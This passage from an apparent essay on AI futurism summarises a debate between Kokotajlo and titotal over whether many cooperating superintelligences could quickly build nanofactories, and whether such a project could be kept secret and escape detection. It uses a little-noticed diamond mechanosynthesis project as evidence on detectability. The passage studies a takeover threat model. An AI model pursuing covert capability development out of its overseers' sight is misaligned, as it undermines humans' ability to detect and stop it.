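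Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed mainly about speed. Kokotajlo guessed that a million cooperating superintelligences had about a 50% chance of producing some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years. He admitted he had made the number up and said titotal's numbers were no better founded. titotal thought the superintelligences would probably fail, and also doubted that so many would exist soon or cooperate. The relevant evidence would be how many rounds of experiments are needed, how long each takes and how long the equipment takes to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes estimates of roughly this kind. An analyst would specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then work out how long they would need to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI says almost nobody is doing this.

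Secrecy can conflict with speed. Running a hundred experiments at once saves time, but it requires more equipment, more orders from suppliers and more people who might ask what the work is for. titotal thought that people who looked for such a project would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed secrecy, and agreed that secrecy would probably make the work significantly harder.

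CBN's history suggests that finding such a project might be harder than titotal expected. In 2023, four years after the Canadian government publicly announced CBN's project, titotal could find barely any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis in scientific literature published after 2013. Titotal, a physicist who had researched the subject and consulted an expert, did not mention the project, even though CBN was not hiding and its staff, suppliers and funders all knew about the work.
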